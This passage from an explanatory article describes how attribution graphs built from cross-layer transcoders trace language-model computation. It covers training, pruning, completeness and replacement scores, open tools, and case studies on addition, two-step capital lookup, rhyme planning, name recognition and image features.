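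In a per-layer transcoder, each feature contributes to the output of one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which turns the active features into predicted MLP outputs:

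a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ. Each row of the encoder matrix E(ℓ) is one feature's direction, and its dot product with the residual stream is that feature's score. JumpReLU sets scores below their feature's threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, a(ℓ), contains the activations of the layer's features. The decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) maps the activations of layer k's features to their contribution to ŷ(ℓ), the CLT's prediction of layer ℓ's MLP output.

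Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

sparsity penalty = λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over features

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted outputs and the real ones, y(ℓ). The second term penalizes the CLT for using many features at once. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all of feature *i*'s decoder vectors joined into one. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c, which sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

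The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had 235 features active per token and an error of 21.7%, so the graphs for the more capable model are based on a less accurate approximation of the model. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. They estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

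A penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, aimed for 360 active features per token in a CLT for Qwen3-8B. Training with JumpReLU stalled at 452, and 41% of the features stopped activating. Their method keeps exactly the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers and sets the rest to zero. Only 3% of its features stopped activating, and it left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for JumpReLU. The middle layers were the hardest to approximate. When the researchers gave every layer the same number of features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A graph for this model therefore relies on a less accurate approximation in the middle layers, where Ameisen and colleagues also find the more abstract features.

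### Why features write to many layers

Cross-layer features shorten the paths in a graph. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path in which every feature represented Copenhagen. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal has to be amplified repeatedly to stay readable. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each amplification, whereas a CLT can represent them all with one feature.

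This shortcut can also remove real steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model takes them, the CLT misrepresents how it works.

### From the trained features to an exact match

Researchers can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's predictions and its attention heads left unchanged. Small errors accumulate because the features at each layer read from a residual stream that earlier predictions have distorted. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers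 kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time can't explain how the model arrived at "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record:

- the attention pattern of every head, meaning how much weight it gives to each position
- the factors by which the model rescales, or normalises, the residual stream before a layer reads it
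- the gap between each MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction, at every layer and token position

The local replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors and adds the reconstruction errors back as constants, so its activations and logits exactly match the original model's on this one prompt.

The exact match is not evidence that the features are good. A CLT with no active features would also produce an exact match, because the constants would contain the entire output of every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. They separately use interventions to test whether the local replacement model still agrees with the original model after a perturbation, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

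### Why frozen attention makes the arrows linear

An attribution graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes (the gaps described above) and the output logits. An arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. This formula only makes sense if the connection is linear, so that doubling the source's activation doubles its effect on the target.

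In the original model, three things prevent this. A head computes its attention weights from the residual stream, so a change in one feature can alter both the head's inputs and its attention weights. Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, which changes with the stream. MLPs apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. Freezing removes the first two obstacles, because a head with fixed attention weights only adds up fixed multiples of its inputs, and normalisation becomes division by a constant. The features replace the MLPs. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, which applies after the feature adds up its inputs.

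Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 5, and that an attention head at the end of the prompt gives the feature's position an attention weight of 0.4. The head transforms the feature's output, and the result has a dot product of 1.5 with the encoder direction of a later feature that promotes words starting with D. The connection has a strength of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so the arrow has a weight of 5 × 0.6 = 3. With the attention weight frozen, doubling the activation doubles the arrow's weight to 6. Without freezing, a stronger "Digital" feature might also raise the attention weight from 0.4 to 0.6, making the effect 10 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 9, and no fixed connection strength could describe the relationship.

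Real graphs have many routes between two features, through different heads and through the residual stream itself. The full formula for an arrow between features adds them all up:

A(s→t) = aₛ · Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · eₜ, summed over the layers ℓ that *s* writes to before *t*

The source writes the vector dₛ(ℓ) to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the target reads from the stream along the direction eₜ. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how the frozen model carries a change in the stream from layer ℓ to the target. It excludes routes through other MLP layers, so an arrow represents a direct effect. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several arrows.

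The arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. If the "Digital" arrow contributes 3 and all the others together contribute −1, its total input is 2.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that one backward pass from a target gives the exact weight of every arrow that ends there. Unlike in edge attribution patching, the gradient introduces no error, because the slope in the frozen model is constant. But the weights are exact only for the frozen model. The graph shows what the attention heads moved from one position to another, but not why they attended to those positions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same freezing to trace features in Gemma-3 4B, which accepts images as well as text.

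### Influence along every path

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers need a way to decide which nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence on the output along all paths, rather than relying on the weights of individual arrows, because a feature may affect the output mostly through other features.

They take the absolute value of every arrow and then rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix A gives the share of each target's input that comes from each source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path. The matrix A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

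B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because the graph has no loops, so no path can be longer than the number of nodes.

A small graph shows how this works. It has one token, one error node, two features and one logit:

- Feature f1 takes 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the error node.
- Feature f2 takes 0.5 from f1 and 0.5 from the error node.
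- The logit takes 0.25 from f1 and 0.75 from f2.

The token can reach the logit in two ways. The path through f1 alone has a strength of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, and the path through f1 and then f2 has a strength of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.28. The token's influence is therefore 0.47. The same calculation for each node gives the logit's row of B:

| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence on the logit |
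|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |
| f2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Token | 0 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

Every path starts at either the token or the error node, so their influences add up to 1. The token's part is the replacement score, which in general is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. In this graph the score is 0.47. The other 0.53 starts at the error node, which nobody can interpret.

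The completeness score is more lenient. It takes each feature and the logit, finds the share of its input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, and averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the logit. The logit itself has a weight of 1. The shares are 0.75 for f1, 0.5 for f2 and 1 for the logit, so

completeness = (0.625 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (0.625 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.78

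The two scores differ because an error node early in a path reduces the replacement score for everything that follows, but affects completeness only at the nodes it feeds directly.

Influence is a fairly good guide to how much a node matters. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time, influence predicted the size of the effect on the model's output better than the features' activations or their direct arrows to the logits did. But influence has no sign, because taking absolute values discards whether an arrow excites or inhibits its target. If a feature's only inputs are +5 from one source and −5 from another, the two cancel, yet each counts as half of the feature's input. Using absolute values keeps inhibitory features in the ranking, but a high influence doesn't show whether a node helped or hindered the answer.

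### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the logits and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. If a graph covers several possible next tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability. They then score each remaining arrow by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring arrows that together make up 98% of the total score. This pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the arrows.

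To measure the loss from pruning, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each deleted feature to the error node at the same layer and position, then recalculate the replacement score. In the small graph, deleting f1 would leave f2 with only error as input. The replacement score would fall from 0.47 to zero because no path from the token would remain, and completeness would fall from 0.78 to 0.43.

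Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different thresholds on another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which ends in "SG":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default thresholds, the graph has 55 nodes, and almost a third of the input to the important nodes comes from errors or deleted features. The researchers say they chose them by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and producing a readable graph. Other groups have adopted the same thresholds, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

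Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser CLT. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 and found that combining them works best. They recommend training with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### What raises the scores

The scores help compare transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which is completed by "telephone", a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37), so the CLT graph had more unbroken paths from the prompt to the answer.

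A higher replacement score does not always mean a better explanation, because using more features can also raise it. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison of four ways to train a CLT, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, 0.589 against 0.617 for their own method. They attribute this to JumpReLU's extra active features, which give influence more routes around the error nodes.

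The extreme case is a graph made of the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that such a graph has a replacement score of 1.0 if it includes every neuron, because the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly. But that graph would be unreadable. When the researchers allowed only 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons, but another set of transcoders, trained with a fixed number of active features, did not.

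The replacement score can also fall as the replacement model's predictions improve. Lindsey and colleagues gave a set of GPT-2 transcoders extra training to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but so did the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. The score measures how much of the replacement model's computation passes through features instead of errors. It doesn't show whether features that produce the right MLP outputs do so by the same computation as the original model.

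### Labels, supernodes and the final diagram

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and at this stage its features are identified only by number. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in early and late layers are usually the easiest to label. Many early features respond to one word or a few related words, while many late ones promote a particular token, and Ameisen and colleagues give these labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers often also have to look at what those features connect to.

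These labels are interpretations and can be wrong. Arithmetic is a good test because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found they had made many mistakes when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusal, where they can't be checked this way.

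The next step is to merge features into supernodes. In the graph for "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to it in different contexts and with different capitalisation. These differences don't matter for the acronym, which depends only on the first letter, and all three features have positive arrows to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into one supernode. Depending on what they want to show, they group features by the contexts that activate them, their effects on the output, or their connections. They tried clustering features automatically, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed.

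An arrow between two boxes combines the arrows between their members. For each feature in the target box, the researchers add up the shares of its input that come from the source box. They then average these totals across the target box's features, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside that box. The boxes vary in size. For example, "say D_", for words or acronyms beginning with D, contains six features, while "say _A", for an A in second place, contains one.

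The diagram for "DAG" has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word leads to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these lead to "say DAG" and the output. A box labelled "say DA_" combines the D and A along the way. Each box also has an arrow straight to the output, for effects that pass through attention heads but no further features. Other boxes represent being inside an acronym and the N already being in the prompt. "National" has almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph does not show.

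Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score this last diagram for completeness, because they omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate a prompt is about maths. They also leave readers to judge whether the supernodes make sense. The scores given earlier therefore apply to graphs with many more nodes than the diagrams most readers see. The main check on the simplified diagram is to suppress or amplify whole boxes and see whether the others respond as the arrows predict.

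### Open tools

When Anthropic published the method, outsiders had no access to its models or code. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library written by participants in the company's fellowship programme. The user supplies a prompt and a model for which transcoders exist. The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. It then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can label features and merge them into supernodes. The library can also set features to new values and rerun the model.

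Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models with up to 14 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though most of these are per-layer transcoders. A small model such as Gemma-2 2B runs on a GPU with only 15 GB of memory.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets people build graphs with the same method without programming. Its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their 2025 account. The site has since added a tool from the OpenMOSS research group that includes attention in the graphs (Neuronpedia, 2026).

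These tools need pretrained transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides a library for training CLTs, labelling their features with a language model and passing them to circuit-tracer. Training a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100s. The training data were the model's activations on 300 million tokens, which would have taken up about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to 4 terabytes, but rounding introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values.

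Draye and colleagues report typical scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. These are well above Zhuo and colleagues' 0.62 and 0.90, but the models, prompts and numbers of active features all differ, so the gap is weak evidence of which CLT is better.

### Grouping features automatically

Labelling and grouping remain slow. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to work through one graph, according to an estimate that Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite. Their alternative is to see how each feature responds to a few related prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it works as follows:

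1. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
2. The program records where each feature in the graph is most active on each probe.
3. Fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles. It may detect a particular word, detect a family of related words, represent a relationship, or promote a word that is about to come.
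4. The program names the feature after the relevant word and merges all features that have the same role and name.

The probes can keep a feature from being mislabeled. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on "is", which suggests that it detects that word. On the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" right before "capital", so it gets the label "Say (capital)" under the rules.

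Birardi and Paulo compared the result with a diagram of the Dallas prompt that people had made by hand on Neuronpedia:

| | Features used | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Grouped by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic version scores higher, but it uses more than 20 times as many features, and adding any features to a diagram tends to raise both scores. The table doesn't show whether the program grouped the features sensibly.

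A swap test gives better evidence. Birardi and Paulo took the same prompt about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features the program had labelled with that state's names, and amplified the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic labels for the Dallas graph, and for 38 with the human labels. Random features from the same layers never worked. Choosing the features with the most influence, regardless of their labels, worked for at most 6 states, even though these features had more total influence than the labelled ones, so the labels contain information that influence alone does not.

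The researchers counted a swap as a success if it worked with any combination of the city, state and capital features, at any amplification strength they tried. They searched the same way for the controls, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are upper estimates of what one fixed setting would achieve. The method succeeded 73% of the time across all pairs of states. On other subjects, it succeeded 78% of the time for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names, while random features never exceeded 8%.

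## What have attribution graphs shown about how models reach answers?

Most findings from attribution graphs come from close study of a few prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each case, they grouped the graph's features, then tested the groups by intervening on the original model. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on other features.

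### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completed with 95. The attribution graph shows several paths running in parallel at different levels of precision. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it added the last digits, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as people learn to do at school, but the graph shows no such sequence.

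One path deals only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path deals with rough size and leads to a feature for sums near 92. A third has intermediate precision. Together, the three paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of these paths lookup-table features, because each works like one entry in an addition table. They also explain why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature adds one contribution from the first number to one from the second. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

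score(1 + 4) + score(2 + 3) = score(1 + 3) + score(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both scores on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature will wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A neuron that applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs has the same problem.

To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing either last-digit group shut down the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. The effects on the answer were less tidy:

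| Features suppressed | Simple prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98, because 9 + 9 = 18 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 92, because 6 + 6 = 12 | 91 |

The simple prediction, that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, fits the first intervention but not the second, and Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt". Both answers stayed in the nineties, which supports the claim that separate paths handle size and last digit. The graph does not explain why the last digit became 1. Setting a feature to a negative value also does more than remove it, because it sends the rest of the path a signal that it would not normally get.

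Lindsey and colleagues got a cleaner result by swapping one feature for another. They found that the lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model correctly predicted that the volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The model was reusing part of its addition circuit, which its correct citations alone could not have shown.

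To look beyond this one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues took the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and calculated how strongly each writes in the direction that another reads. These connection strengths do not depend on the prompt. Most of the connections made sense and repeated the pattern in the graph, from features for the inputs to lookup features to features for the sum. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

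### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has the same two routes as the Gemma-2 2B graph described earlier, one through Texas and one straight from Dallas to Austin. On the route through Texas, features for Texas combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model name something other than a capital.

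The researchers then built a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and took the California features from it. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from a separate representation of the state. The swap does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas, though, because the direct route from Dallas to Austin was also available. Some other swaps required activating the new features more strongly, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

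The two-step route also appears without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons. They found 257 neurons with a large share of the influence and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, again produced capitals of other states.

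The diagram's labels are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". But at least one neuron had a consistent role on other prompts. Arora and colleagues varied the strength of a "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different states. On most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

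Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran a wider test on Gemma-2 2B. They wrote 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and had GPT-5 mini label and group the features in each graph. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97 graphs. It missed the features in two of the other three, and they were absent from the third. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability, even on questions the model had got wrong.

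This is much better evidence of a general mechanism than one graph about Dallas, but it covers only one kind of question and doesn't show which route contributed more to each answer.

### Planning a rhyme

An attribution graph indicated that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet, and after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", important features were active on the line break. There, features for the rhyme sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the last word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and select a rhyme only at the last word, since language models write one token at a time.

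Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Activating a "green" feature taken from another poem could make the line end with "green", which doesn't rhyme. These interventions worked only when applied at the line break. A separate graph for the word "like" showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons, so the planned word influenced the line well before its end.

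To test whether this happened in other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This test measured how the model responds to a planned word, but not how often it plans one unaided. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have been planning, or the cross-layer transcoder may have lacked the right features.

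Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set out two conditions for calling something a plan in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later, and not as the very next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" without that representation, so this does not count as planning in this sense.

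Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and its attribution graphs contained features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant".

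When the researchers set these features to zero, the models did worse on the "an" cases. Raising the features to five times their usual strength corrected many failures, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor strengthening the features had much effect on the "a" cases, where models can succeed by choosing the more common article.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an". They boosted the planning features again while holding all other features at their original values. The effect was much weaker, so a good part of it must normally pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

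Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and injected those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only about 60% of the time. To test the second condition, they removed the last word from both the line written under steering and the model's original line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the earlier words in the steered line had made that rhyme little more likely.

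The graphs suggest that the Qwen models begin a couplet's second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line ending appear to cause attention heads to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also had features for a specific coming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night", which looks like planning a few words ahead.

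Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, have since looked for rhyme planning without building graphs, testing Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) could often predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3 27B. It had almost no effect in the other models, where the rhyme continued to depend on activations at the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is large.

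A model can therefore have information about a rhyme at the line break without using it there. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude does use it there, but not all language models do.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion about planning. They tested 23 open models and found both kinds of planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked each model to complete that line without seeing the first. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

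This need not conflict with the Qwen-3 results, because the tests measure different things. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test if only its last few words lead up to the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning over that distance. The evidence for planning a whole line in advance still comes mainly from Claude. Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence rests on a few examples in a closed model and that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

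### Recognising a name

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The name is obscure enough that any answer would have been a guess. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The graphs suggest that refusal is the model's default, rather than a response triggered by unfamiliar names.

In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features gets input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. It also gets input from features for unfamiliar names, which also appear to be active by default whenever a name comes up. In the Jordan graph, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and so allow other features to promote the name of a sport.

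If this is right, activating the "known answer" features should make the model answer questions about people it doesn't recognize. When Lindsey and colleagues activated them on the Batkin prompt, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

In one test, activating the features for unfamiliar names on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. The researchers also had to set features to values far above those on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. The successful tests show that the "known answer" features can override a refusal, but they are weaker evidence that these features determine whether the model answers an ordinary prompt.

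The circuit helped explain an actual error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study of this circuit, it said it could not confidently name one. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The model seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question. The wrong answer alone would not show whether this had happened or the model had a false memory of who wrote the paper.

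### From an image to a word

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to images in Gemma-3 4B. The researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". In the graph, features for a planet's appearance lead to more specific features, which lead to one that responds both to pictures of Mars and to its name. Features that combine appearance and meaning like this emerged only from about layer 20 of the model's 34.

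The researchers then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features for Earth taken from the graph of a second picture. Both the later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. Unlike in the similar swap of Texas for California, the researchers ran these interventions on the replacement model, so the result doesn't show whether the original model would respond the same way.

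The researchers also traced a mistake in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers, asked how many there were, and answered 5. In the graph, a visual feature for hands with five fingers led directly to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six, and the score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. This suggests that the model did not count six fingers and then override the count with general knowledge about hands. On another task, the model did have features for groups of three objects, so it can do some visual counting.

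The researchers suspect that the image encoder, which converts the picture into vectors for the language model, barely registered the extra finger. Alternatively, the later layers may not have used that information. The graph can't show which explanation is right, because the transcoders may have failed to learn a feature for six. The study covers one model, relies on features grouped by hand, and includes no quantitative evaluation of the circuits.

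### Other prompts

None of these cases shows how often a model uses the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. Even closely related prompts can have rather different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and labelled 27 features as independent of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing the graphs alone would underestimate how much the three computations share.

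*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in graphs that trace what leads a probe to detect a concept such as toxicity, rather than what leads to the next token. Across 100 prompts for each concept, the graphs shared a core of features but otherwise varied from prompt to prompt. The core was clearest for toxicity and sentiment, and less clear for reasoning. Some overlap was to be expected, because the researchers selected core features that predicted the probe's output well, which would favour features that recur.

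Some kinds of structure may be visible only across many prompts. In their five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graph for a single sum instead shows lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, because training a transcoder preserves information about the numbers but not necessarily their geometric arrangement.

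The published cases are also a selected sample. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the Claude study, estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, though it says this is hard to quantify. The researchers chose their examples from that quarter, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They report that many of the results surprised them, but they had not written down their predictions beforehand.

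Patel and colleagues took a less selective approach, building graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. A language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed ten themselves, judging two to be interesting. This result is not comparable to the estimate of a quarter, because they were looking for surprises rather than every graph that made sense. In one of the two, Gemma-2 2B was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the sentence never mentions water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

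## What do attribution graphs leave out?

Lindsey and colleagues gained little insight from attribution graphs for most of the prompts they tried, and Ameisen and colleagues published some of the failures. In several of these, every arrow in the graph may well be correct, but the graph leaves out the part of the computation that determined the answer.

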